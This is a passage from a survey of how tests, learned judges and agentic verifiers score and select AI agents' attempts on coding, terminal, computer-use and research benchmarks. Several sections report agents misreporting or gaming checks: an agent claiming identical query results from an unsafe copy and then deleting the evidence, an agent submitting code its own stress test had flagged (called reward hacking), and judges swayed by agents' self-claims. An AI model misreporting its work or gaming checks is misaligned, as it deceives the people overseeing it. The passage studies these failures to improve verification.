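For example, if half of all attempts succeed and *g* has fallen to 20%, M is 4, which means that such a history of scores is four times as common among failures as among successes. The method then finds the highest M that each successful attempt in a separate part of the data reached, and sets the threshold so that only a small share of successful attempts, such as 10%, should ever cross it. Because the method uses each attempt's maximum, that limit covers the entire attempt, however many checks there are, so errors do not compound as they do in repeated pruning.

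With the researchers' settings, guaranteeing a 10% limit requires at least 49 successful attempts to set the threshold, and a 1% limit requires at least 765. The guarantee also assumes that new attempts resemble the ones in the calibration data, so a user who changes the generator should recalibrate.

The researchers compared stopping rules on HotpotQA with a false-alarm limit of 40%. The evaluator, Claude Haiku 3.5, estimated the chance of success after each tool call.

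| Stopping rule | Failing attempts stopped | Successful attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Set a threshold for the score from calibration data | 36% | 12% |
| *E-valuator* | 78% | 31% |

The first rule exceeded the limit by a wide margin. *E-valuator* stayed within it and caught more than twice as many failures as the only other rule that did. However, the limit covers only attempts that would have succeeded but were stopped, and a poor evaluator will still let most failing attempts continue.

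The token savings were modest in some cases. On MATH, the method used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, with accuracy falling from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as many tokens and kept 84% of the correct answers. The best reported result kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The researchers did not test whether an agent could solve more tasks by using the saved tokens for new attempts.

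## For coding agents, how do tests, learned judges and oracle signals compare?

An evaluator for a coding agent can run a patch against tests that the agent writes or finds in the repository. It can also use a learned judge, a model that reads and scores the patch or the whole trajectory. Researchers then use the benchmark's hidden tests to determine whether the chosen patch counts as correct. Each of these signals is sometimes wrong, often about different patches.

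### Three verdicts on one bug fix

Suppose the bug report for the birthday function doesn't say which date to return in a non-leap year for someone born on 29 February. The agent makes four attempts at a fix and writes one test, which checks only that the function no longer crashes.

| Patch | Agent's own test | Repository's existing tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the error and returns nothing | pass | pass | fail |
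| Returns 28 February | pass | pass | pass |
| Returns 1 March | pass | pass | fail |
| Returns 28 February, even for people born on 1 March | pass | fail | fail |

All four patches pass the agent's test. The existing regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works, catch the patch that breaks 1 March birthdays. Neither the agent's test nor the regression tests distinguish the patch that hides the error from the real fixes. A stricter test would check the returned date, but the agent would have to decide which date to expect. If it has misunderstood the bug report, it may put the same mistake into both the patch and the test.

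A learned judge could reject a patch that hides an error by reading it. It also works when the repository has no working container. But it does not run the patch, so it can miss mistakes that appear only during execution, and it may accept the agent's claim that the fix works.

The hidden tests accept only 28 February because the project's maintainers chose that date. The 1 March patch also fits the bug report, but it fails for a reason the agent could not have known. Hidden tests can also be too lenient. The original HumanEval tests, for example, passed buggy programs.

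### Generated tests and a learned judge on the same attempts

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared tests and a learned judge on the same set of patches. The patches came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, fine-tuned on 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. With 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct for 64.4% of tasks, so perfect selection would have added 30 percentage points.

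A second agent wrote the tests. The team trained it from the same base model on 2,203 test-writing sessions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with little filtering for quality. The agent explores the repository, reads the existing tests, runs its drafts and produces a script of ten tests. Each test reports whether the bug is gone, still there, or hidden behind another error. A patch scores one point for every generated test it passes, but only if it does at least as well on the regression tests as every other candidate.

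The judge is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model fine-tuned on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful. It takes the task, the trajectory and the final patch as input, and its YES-or-NO answer becomes a score the same way SWE-RM's does.

Selection by tests levelled off at 43.7% and selection by the judge at 42.8%, a difference too small to matter on 500 tasks. Each method recovered less than a third of the gap.

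### Why each one levels off

The tests fail mainly because they leave too many ties. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The paper's formula is strict. It excludes a test that some correct patch passes if even one wrong patch also passes, which becomes more likely with more candidates. When a correct patch and three wrong ones all pass the same number of tests, the test score cannot rank them, and further attempts mostly enlarge the tied group.

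Many of the generated tests were bad. Some passed on the unrepaired code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed even on the reference fix, usually because of errors in the test. In one script for the web framework Django, most tests stopped with an unhandled exception, so they gave no information about the patch. On a small number of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were what Jain and colleagues call toxic, meaning that a wrong patch passes and the correct ones fail.

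The judge's scores are finer and rarely tie, but they depend on more than the patch. The researchers retrained the judge with parts of its input removed.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy on single attempts | Success choosing among 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and patch | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch alone | 68.0% | 37.6% |

They conclude that the judge relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, which can mislead it. In one failed repair of the mathematics library SymPy, the judge answered YES, and the model's attention was highest on the agent's own claims that the fix worked and handled edge cases. But attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's answer, and the table supports a weaker conclusion. Removing the thoughts lowered the score by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, while removing the whole trajectory lowered it by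 5.2. Most of the trajectory's benefit therefore seems to come from the agent's commands and their output, which often includes the results of tests the agent ran. A judge that runs no code itself may still be using evidence from execution.

### Combining the two scores

Jain and colleagues add the judge's score, which lies between 0 and 1, to the number of generated tests a patch passes, so the score can break ties but cannot outweigh a whole test. They also use the judge to exclude all patches outside its top *n* before counting the tests. In the following invented example, the judge keeps its top three of four patches, and all four do equally well on the regression tests.

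| Patch | Tests passed | Judge's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 0.62 | 8.62 |
| Wrong, but passes the same tests | 8 | 0.35 | 8.35 |
| Wrong, with a confident write-up | 6 | 0.97 | 6.97 |
| Wrong, but favoured by a toxic test | 9 | 0.05 | excluded |

The combined score picks the correct patch, whereas the tests alone would pick the one favoured by the toxic test and the judge alone would pick the one with the confident write-up.

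On SWE-bench Verified, the combination reached 49.4% with 16 attempts and 51.0% with 26. At 26 attempts it recovered 55% of the gap, nearly twice as much as either method alone. On another 13.4% of tasks, the system had at least one correct patch but did not choose one.

Adding only the regression tests to the judge raised success from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding the generated tests raised it further to 51.0%. More than half of the gain from testing therefore came from tests already in the repository. Replacing the generated tests with tests from Agentless, an earlier repair system whose test writer does not explore the repository, lowered success from 51.0% to 48.8%. Removing the exclusion rule instead lowered it to 49.8%. These drops are only 11 and 6 tasks, so they are less certain than the gain of about 40 tasks from combining tests with the judge.

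Running the testing agent more often can also raise success more than generating more patches, and at lower cost. In one configuration, 16 repair attempts gave a success rate of 47.6%. Five more repair attempts raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%. The researchers say that a testing run usually costs considerably less than a repair run.

### Similar selection results, different judges

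The agent submits only the patch with the highest score, so two judges can select equally well and still score the other patches differently, as in this example with four attempts.

| Attempt | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both judges select a correct patch. Judge A scores the correct patch higher in all four correct–wrong pairs, while judge B does so in only two. An acceptance threshold of 0.5 would classify every patch correctly with judge A, but with judge B it would accept a wrong patch and reject a correct one.

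Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that gave nearly equal selection gains but had very different AUCs and calibration errors. Each was trained on 20,000 attempts. The better model's training data had two successes for every failure and came from several generators working on several collections of tasks. The other model's data had one success for every four failures and came from a single collection, with attempts by a model that wasn't among the generators under test. Because the training sets differed in several ways at once, the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

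A separate experiment varied only the ratio of successes to failures and kept the total amount of training data fixed. The table shows the results for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt.

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Success choosing among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
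| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Calibration error more than quadrupled between the top and bottom rows, while the number of tasks solved by the selected attempts fell by only two. A judge trained mostly on failures probably learns to give low scores, so it scores attempts from a generator that usually succeeds too low but still ranks them in much the same order.

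AUC can be just as misleading about selection. On attempts by the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-Gym verifier, an older judge, had an AUC of 0.776, and the final SWE-RM model had 0.783. Yet selection with the SWE-Gym verifier reached 51.2%, slightly below the generator's single-attempt rate of 51.6%, while selection with SWE-RM reached 62.0%. Shum and colleagues pooled all 16,000 attempts to calculate AUC, so it partly measures how well a judge tells easy tasks from hard ones.

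A judge that could read 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of attempts because the rest were too long, and selection with it reached 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and selection reached 74.4%. The SWE-Gym verifier has a limit of 32,000 tokens, so some of its disadvantage may come from how much it could read rather than how well it judged. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes selected worse as the number of candidates grew, which the researchers attribute to rare, unfamiliar attempts that received very high scores.

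Tests and judges also complemented each other as rewards for training an agent. The agent reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on hidden-test results alone, and 54.8% when SWE-RM's score was added. Trained on SWE-RM's score alone, it improved quickly at first but then fell behind, probably because nothing corrected the judge's mistakes.

### A judge that predicts the test report

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) aimed to train coding agents without a container for every repository. One model predicts the output of the agent's commands. Another, the judge, predicts the result of the final tests by writing an imaginary test report and then giving a verdict.

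The judge reasons through the code, predicts which tests would pass or fail, and gives a reward of 1 if all required tests would pass and 0 otherwise. To create its training data, the team ran real tests and had a reasoning model write an explanation that led to each known result. With 4,000 training examples, the explanations raised the judge's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. To rank candidates, the team averages the rewards from three reports on each patch. However, they set the sampling temperature to 0, which should make the three reports nearly identical, so averaging may add little.

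Sun and colleagues used three judges to choose among the same eight attempts by their 32-billion-parameter agent, which solved 55.0% of tasks in one attempt. The new judge raised this to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% for the judge from *R2E-Gym* and 59.6% for one from OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. Results with the new judge were still improving at eight candidates, while those with the *R2E-Gym* judge had levelled off at about five. Sun and colleagues credit the simulated report, which they say bases the verdict on how the code would execute rather than on impressions from a long trajectory.

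However, the new judge has information that the other two lack. Its input includes the reference patch, the code of the hidden tests, and a summary of the intended fix that another model wrote after seeing both. It is instructed to compare the agent's patch with the reference, while the other judges have to work out what a correct fix would be. The nine-point lead could therefore come from the simulated report, the extra information, or both. The paper reports no run of the new judge without the extra information.

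Two details suggest that the answer key mattered. The team prompted GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model, to do the same job without special training, and it was slightly more accurate than the trained judge (76.8% against 75.4%). The attempts may also have put the older judges at a disadvantage, because a model rather than a real container produced the output of the agent's commands, whereas the *R2E-Gym* judge had learned from real output.

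Even with the answer key, the new judge was far from an oracle. Its precision was 77.9%, and it accepted 77.0% of correct attempts. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it also accepted about 27% of wrong ones. It can still be useful for training, where reference patches are available. But an agent fixing a new bug has neither a reference patch nor hidden tests, so a deployed agent could not expect to reach 68.2% with this judge.

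### The verifiers side by side

The table collects results on SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen3-Coder rows come from Shum and colleagues and include tests and a judge from DeepSWE, a later project that developed both from the *R2E-Gym* designs. The table lists the gap recovered only where the oracle result is available as a number. Sun and colleagues plot the oracle's results but do not state the value at eight attempts.

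| Generator | Evaluator | N | Single attempt | Selected | Oracle | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym-32B | Generated and regression tests | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
| R2E-Gym-32B | R2E-Gym judge | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
| R2E-Gym-32B | Tests and judge | 16 | 34.4% | 49.4% | – | – |
| R2E-Gym-32B | Tests and judge | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| SWE-World-32B | R2E-Gym judge | 8 | 55.0% | 59.4% | – | – |
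| SWE-World-32B | OpenHands judge | 8 | 55.0% | 59.6% | – | – |
| SWE-World-32B | SWE-World judge, with answer key | 8 | 55.0% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Agentless tests | 32 | 51.6% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | DeepSWE tests | 32 | 51.6% | 54.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | SWE-Gym judge | 32 | 51.6% | 51.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | DeepSWE judge | 32 | 51.6% | 53.2% | – | – |
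| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | SWE-RM judge | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | Agentless tests | 32 | 67.0% | 65.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | DeepSWE tests | 32 | 67.0% | 67.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | SWE-Gym judge | 32 | 67.0% | 65.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | DeepSWE judge | 32 | 67.0% | 66.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | SWE-RM judge | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | – | – |

Only rows with the same generator and N allow a direct comparison of evaluators. SWE-RM's 74.6% is far above the 51.0% from *R2E-Gym*, but SWE-RM's generator already solved 67.0% unaided. The *R2E-Gym* combination added more, 16.6 points against 7.6, partly because its weaker generator left more room for improvement. Comparing the share of the gap recovered doesn't remove this problem, since the 78% that Sunkaraneni and colleagues reported for GPT-5.4 nano came from a gap of only 12 points.

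Evaluators within a group can be compared without knowing the oracle's value, because the gap to the oracle is the same for all of them. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-RM gained 10.4 points and the DeepSWE tests gained 3.0, so SWE-RM recovered about three and a half times as much of the gap.

An evaluator that helps one generator may not help a stronger one. In the rows for Qwen3-Coder-Max, three of the four older evaluators, choosing among 32 attempts, picked slightly worse patches than a single attempt would have produced, and the fourth gained only 0.6 points. The shortfalls are between four and ten tasks, so the evaluators may have been no worse than random. The same kinds of evaluator had added eight or nine points for the weaker generator they were built for. A stronger generator's wrong patches may be harder to recognise, and its trajectories may be too long for an older judge to read.

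Neither tests nor judges were consistently better. The DeepSWE tests did slightly better than the DeepSWE judge on both generators, but SWE-RM, another judge, beat both by a wide margin. Running code therefore doesn't automatically make a score more reliable. A test score's reliability depends on what the tests check, much as a judge's depends on its training and what it reads.

### When the oracle rejects a correct patch

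Gap recovered is calculated as if the hidden tests were always right, but Brown and colleagues found that the unreliable test suites in SWE-bench Lite sometimes rejected even the official fix. Two issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official fixes sorted the items, but some of the model's patches did not, and those passed on some runs and failed on others.

They also ran the test suites in CodeContests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of 122 problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed. Some problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem specifies a positive number, because a program created them by altering existing tests. Repair benchmarks have similar faults. Shum and colleagues, citing OpenAI, note that tests from real repositories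 are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue.

The effect on a measured gap depends on whether the tests reject every correct patch or only some. If they reject every correct patch the generator writes, the task counts as a failure for a single attempt, for the evaluator and for the oracle. This lowers coverage and makes the generator look weaker than it is, but the failure is not attributed to the evaluator.

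If the tests accept some correct patches and arbitrarily reject others, the evaluator is blamed for failures it didn't cause. Suppose the generator always repairs the birthday function correctly, but returns 1 March in 30% of attempts and 28 February in the rest, and the hidden tests accept only 1 March. With eight attempts, the oracle finds a patch that passes 94% of the time. An evaluator that perfectly recognises correct patches has no basis for choosing among the eight, so it picks one at random and passes 30% of the time. That is no better than random selection without an evaluator, so it appears to have recovered none of the gap between random selection and the oracle, even though it made no mistake.

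A few tasks like this can noticeably change a benchmark's results. In the next table, they make up 10% of the tasks, and the tests for the rest are sound.

| | Sound tasks (90%) | Arbitrary tests (10%) | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Perfect evaluator | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Hidden tests as oracle | 80% | 94% | 81% |

The perfect evaluator appears to recover only 74% of the gap. A better judge could close the remaining 6 points only by learning to predict the maintainers' unstated choices. A judge that can read the hidden tests doesn't have to predict these choices, because it can see that the tests require 1 March. This may partly explain why the *SWE-World* judge did so well.

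Tests that sometimes pass a wrong patch also exaggerate the gap. If all 26 attempts at a task are wrong, but each has an independent 5% chance of passing an unreliable test suite, at least one will pass 74% of the time. When one does, the oracle counts the task as solvable, and an evaluator that correctly rejects all 26 patches appears to have missed a good one.

The same faults affect the judges through their training labels. Shum and colleagues labelled attempts by their test results and removed tasks that no attempt had solved, because such tasks often had unfair tests or vague descriptions. This filter removes tasks whose tests reject every attempt, but it can keep a task whose test accepts one valid date and rejects the other, so the judge learns that some correct patches are wrong.

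## How well do learned judges guide search where no tests exist?

Much of the work people might give an agent has no test suite. Examples include issuing a refund, changing a phone setting and piecing together an answer from ten web pages. A search for the best attempt at such a task has to rely on a learned judge.

### What the judge sees

Most judges read a record of the attempt. What that record includes and omits depends on the kind of work.

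| Kind of task | Typical record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Screenshots or page text, and clicks | Whether the site accepted the last action |
| Computer use | Screenshots and actions | Saved files, settings and background processes |
| Terminal work | Commands and their output | Files that the agent changed but never printed |
| Research by web search | Queries, passages and the final answer | Sources that the agent didn't open |
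| Customer service | The conversation and tool calls | Whether the company's database is now correct |

A failed attempt can still have a convincing record, because the agent chooses which checks to run and may choose the wrong ones. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Kwok, Li and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The agent reported in two attempts that the old and new queries gave identical results, but only one attempt passed the hidden check.

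The successful agent ran the old query to the end, which took 5 minutes and 3 seconds. The other agent gave up after 5 minutes and 2 seconds, copied the database, added indexes to speed up the copy, and ran the old query there. Indexes can change the order of tied rows, and the query returned only the first 500, so the copy was not a safe reference. The comparison succeeded anyway, and the agent then deleted the copy and both outputs.

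The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the flaw but described it as if it were minor. When Kwok and colleagues had it score both attempts from 1 to 5, it gave them the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations.

### Finer scores from the same record

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it outputs one. An ordinary judge gives only the score it outputs, while LLM-as-a-Verifier averages all possible scores, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge gives one attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another attempt a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 5 for both, but the averages are 4.90 and 4.55.

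The judge sees two attempts at the same task side by side and scores both on a 20-level scale. The program repeats this several times for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. An attempt's score is

R = (1 / CK) · Σ p(v) · φ(v)

where C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats, p(v) is the probability of score level v, and φ(v) is that level's numerical value. The sum runs over all criteria, repeats and levels.

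Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful Terminal-Bench attempt above a failed one at the same task.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From any single criterion to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. An ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of pairs after one evaluation and 5.5% after 16, but even then it was no more accurate than the new method was after one. Breaking a tie can also favour the wrong attempt. On the database query, the ordinary judge never favoured the failed attempt, but averaging over 20 levels favoured it in 23 of 100 evaluations and the successful attempt in the other 77.

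Using GPT-5.5 to analyze each pair helped more than any of these refinements. Like some other commercial models, GPT-5.5 does not reveal its token probabilities, so the researchers had it write an analysis and gave the analysis to Gemini to score. With a single evaluation, this method was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.7% for Gemini alone and 74.9% for scores that GPT-5.5 wrote as text.

### From ranked pairs to solved tasks

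The program chooses among several attempts by running a tournament. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets any position bias. It then compares the leaders with each other and with the remaining attempts. In a test with 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing the winner by comparing every pair raised success to 67.4%, and a tournament with half as many comparisons reached 66.3%.

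The main experiments used stronger generators and fewer attempts, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Benchmark and generator | N | Single attempt | Selected | Oracle | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 tasks, so selection solved about three more tasks than a single attempt, and the oracle would have solved another five. On SWE-bench Verified, the single-attempt figure is the average of three models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, is listed at 76.8% on the benchmark's leaderboard, so selection gained only about 1.4 points over always using that model. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated health records, selecting among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised success from 70.2%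 to 73.3%.

The same judge can also choose individual actions. Having it pick from nine candidates at each step raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a customer-service benchmark, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. These gains are about as large as those Bhandari and colleagues got with stronger evaluators for terminal agents.

Its scores are less useful for telling whether an unfinished attempt is failing. The rank correlation between the score and the number of steps taken was 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones. The score usually rose in both cases, so a rising score alone is weak evidence of success. The level of the score may still distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, since rank correlation ignores how far a score rises.

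### Checking the outcome instead of scoring the record

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* that scoring the records of attempts gives candidates scores that are too close together. They ran LLM-as-a-Verifier on 36 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, each with five attempts, of which some had passed and others had failed. Of the 180 scores, 139 lay between 0.45 and 0.55. Across the 36 tasks, the median score gap was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 on 14 of them.

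These gaps are between the two highest scores for each task, not between the scores of correct and wrong attempts. If the two highest-scoring attempts are both correct, a tiny gap does no harm.

Some of the clustering may also come from the scoring formula. LLM-as-a-Verifier rescales each score R to lie between 0 and 1 and converts a pair of scores into a preference:

preference for A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

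The difference between two scores is at most 1, so the preference always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. An attempt that scores 15 out of 20 gets a preference of only 0.57 over one that scores 10. If the plotted scores are averages of such preferences, as their range suggests, many would fall near 0.5 even with a good judge. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, also doesn't provide token probabilities, so the test used its printed scores and left out the method's main feature.

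The stronger argument for Agent-as-a-Verifier is what it can find out. It gives each attempt a verdict backed by checks on the files and programs that the agent left behind:

1. One model breaks the attempt down into claims. Another lists what a correct result must satisfy, using only the task and information from before the attempt, so the agent's own account can't lower the standard.
2. A third model looks for ways in which these requirements are too weak or too strict.
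3. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it, and review whether it really settled the question.
4. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. A crashed check never counts as a pass, and a record alone can't verify the final result.

For the database query, such a check could run both queries on the original database, however long that took.

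Sun and colleagues tested the system on five published attempts at each of 89 tasks. They replayed the recorded commands in containers to recreate each attempt's final state. All five attempts had passed on 50 tasks and none had passed on three, so only the other 36 tasks, which had a mix of passing and failing attempts, test the evaluator.

| Evaluator | Solved, all 89 tasks | Solved, 36 mixed tasks |
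|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, printed scores, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Oracle | 86 | 36 |

With the same model as judge, checking the outcome solved six more tasks. Its lead over the best published version of LLM-as-a-Verifier is only about two tasks, too few to settle which is better. The researchers counted a task as solved if any top-ranked attempt was correct, even when a wrong attempt tied with it. This rule may favour a system with five verdicts over one whose scores rarely tie.

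### Why checks still fail, and what they cost

Agent-as-a-Verifier missed six mixed tasks, for three reasons. In two, it verified a failed attempt because it treated data the agent had produced as the standard. One of these tasks was to recover a damaged database, and the verifier compared the answer with the agent's own repaired copy. In two others, it refuted the only correct attempt because it read a requirement too literally. One task named three Python libraries, and the verifier rejected a program that also imported the standard module "sys". In the last two, the sandbox couldn't run the decisive check.

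A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, corrected some other mistakes. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and return the fifth. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted a wrong answer because it relied on the agent's own ranking, whereas Terra gave the attempt only a partial verdict. Terra still made the mistakes with the repaired database and the "sys" import.

In at least one case, the verifier seems to have been right and the benchmark wrong. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. After testing 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one for which the program's answer failed the condition stated in the task. The benchmark's correctness tests used only ordinary random matrices, so the program passed. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, although it could also be an ordinary rounding bug, since the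 failing matrix had entries around 10²³. However, the agent submitted the program unchanged even though its own stress test had reported a similar failure.

These checks took tens of minutes per attempt, while generating an attempt took about three minutes and cost two cents. LLM-as-a-Verifier needed about five comparisons per task, each lasting a few seconds.

The team also let an agent consult the verifier while it worked. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the verifier and 63 without it. It solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and six only without it, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. But the agent with the verifier received counterexamples and had to continue if it tried to stop without a certificate, so it had more help and time than an agent that only chooses among finished attempts.

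### Looking behind the screenshots

Computer-use agents work through windows and buttons, and a screenshot of the last window may not show whether the agent saved a file or changed a setting. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VAGEN, a verifier that checks screenshots first and inspects the computer only when necessary.

VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and opinions, so mistaken reasoning is less likely to influence the verdict. If the evidence is unclear, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots. If that is not enough, it runs commands or operates the computer itself. For example, it can open a shop's order page to check whether the agent has bought a book.

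The comparison of judges used attempts at 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the attempts and was the model behind every judge, and humans decided which attempts had succeeded. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and true-positive rates.

| What the judge uses | Accuracy | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted |
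|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% | 72.8% | 24% |
| Final screenshot and all actions | 79.8% | 77.2% | 15% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 88.2% | 25% |
| Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 89.5% | 25% |
| ProRe, an earlier verifier that probes the computer | 87.3% | 90.8% | 19% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 95.2% | 11% |

Giving judges more screenshots helped them recognise correct attempts, but they still accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. VAGEN reduced both false negatives and false positives, and the reduction in false positives should matter most when the search is wide.

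VAGEN's advantage over ProRe was smaller on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. VAGEN was 93.1% accurate and ProRe 91.4%, a difference of about two attempts. VAGEN couldn't run commands there, and Cui and colleagues think ProRe made fewer errors because the phone environment is simpler.

For best-of-N selection, the agent submits the accepted attempt with the highest VAGEN confidence, or a random attempt if VAGEN rejects them all. Cui and colleagues report that five attempts with VAGEN did as well as eight with the other judges. Each check took an average of 17 steps, compared with 28 or 29 for the attempt itself, so verification adds about 60% more steps. The verifier also needs the computer to be as the agent left it. When the researchers repeated checks on one machine, they allowed only actions that read information, because changing a file could destroy the evidence for the next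 check.

VAGEN's accuracy has been taken as evidence that verifying a task is easier than completing it. By the benchmark's scripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of tasks and judged 83.1% of attempts correctly. But these percentages aren't directly comparable, because a judge that accepted every attempt would have scored 55.9%.

### Choosing among sixteen web searches

Research agents search for documents, read them and give an answer. Majority voting over several attempts ignores what the agent read in each one. *TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) trains a small selector that also uses this evidence.

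TRACE builds a graph of every query and passage from all the attempts, and links passages from the same document. If one attempt finds a company's founding date in an annual report and another finds the founder's name on a different page of that report, the graph links the two passages. Information from one can then affect the other attempt's score, whereas voting only counts the attempts' answers. TRACE scores each answer using its own attempt's queries and passages, along with the number of attempts that gave the same answer. It was trained on 2,655 questions with both correct and incorrect attempts.

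It was tested with two search agents on three benchmarks of multi-step research questions. A single attempt succeeded 59.7% of the time on average.

| Attempts | Majority voting | TRACE | Oracle | Gap recovered by TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.5% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 65% |
| 4 | 69.7% | 71.5% | 80.1% | 58% |
| 8 | 73.8% | 75.3% | 86.1% | 59% |
| 16 | 75.5% | 78.6% | 90.9% | 61% |

Voting recovered about half of the gap with 16 attempts, and TRACE recovered another tenth. A language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers, so its errors could affect all these figures.

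TRACE's gain was uneven. On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, the gpt-oss-120B agent succeeded on 66.0% with voting and 74.3% with TRACE. But choosing the attempt with the fewest tool calls reached 72.7%, so most of that gain did not require reading the evidence. The same shortcut did worse than a single attempt on GAIA with the other agent (51.5% against 55.4%), so it is unreliable.

TRACE depends on attempts that find different information. On a separate set of simpler questions, it beat voting by only 0.7 and 0.3 points for two agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their attempts retrieved mostly the same passages, so the links added little new information. However, TRACE takes little compute. It used 0.27 GPU-hours on 3,125 of the simpler questions, while having Qwen3-32B read the attempts and write a combined answer took 3.3 to 70 GPU-hours, depending on the method.

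### Judges that an agent's own model writes

A customer-service agent can tell a customer that a refund has gone through without having issued it, or issue a refund that company policy forbids. A judge therefore needs access to both the database and the policy.

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had the agent's own model write its judges. Their system, SelfSuite, gives the model three sample tasks without solutions and a description of the environment, its policies and its tools. The model writes one to three judges, which then stay fixed. A typical set checks the final state, compliance with policy, and unwanted side effects. After each attempt, a program reads the relevant database records and passes them to the judges.

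If the judges reject an attempt, the agent tries once more with a summary of their objections. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores higher by a set margin. SelfSuite also keeps a memory of lessons from earlier tasks.

The researchers tested it on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, and on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, where agents serve simulated airline, shop and telecom customers. GPT-5.5 served as both the generator and the judges. Each result in the table comes from a single run.

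| Tasks | Share the judges passed | Success, first attempt | Success, submitted attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
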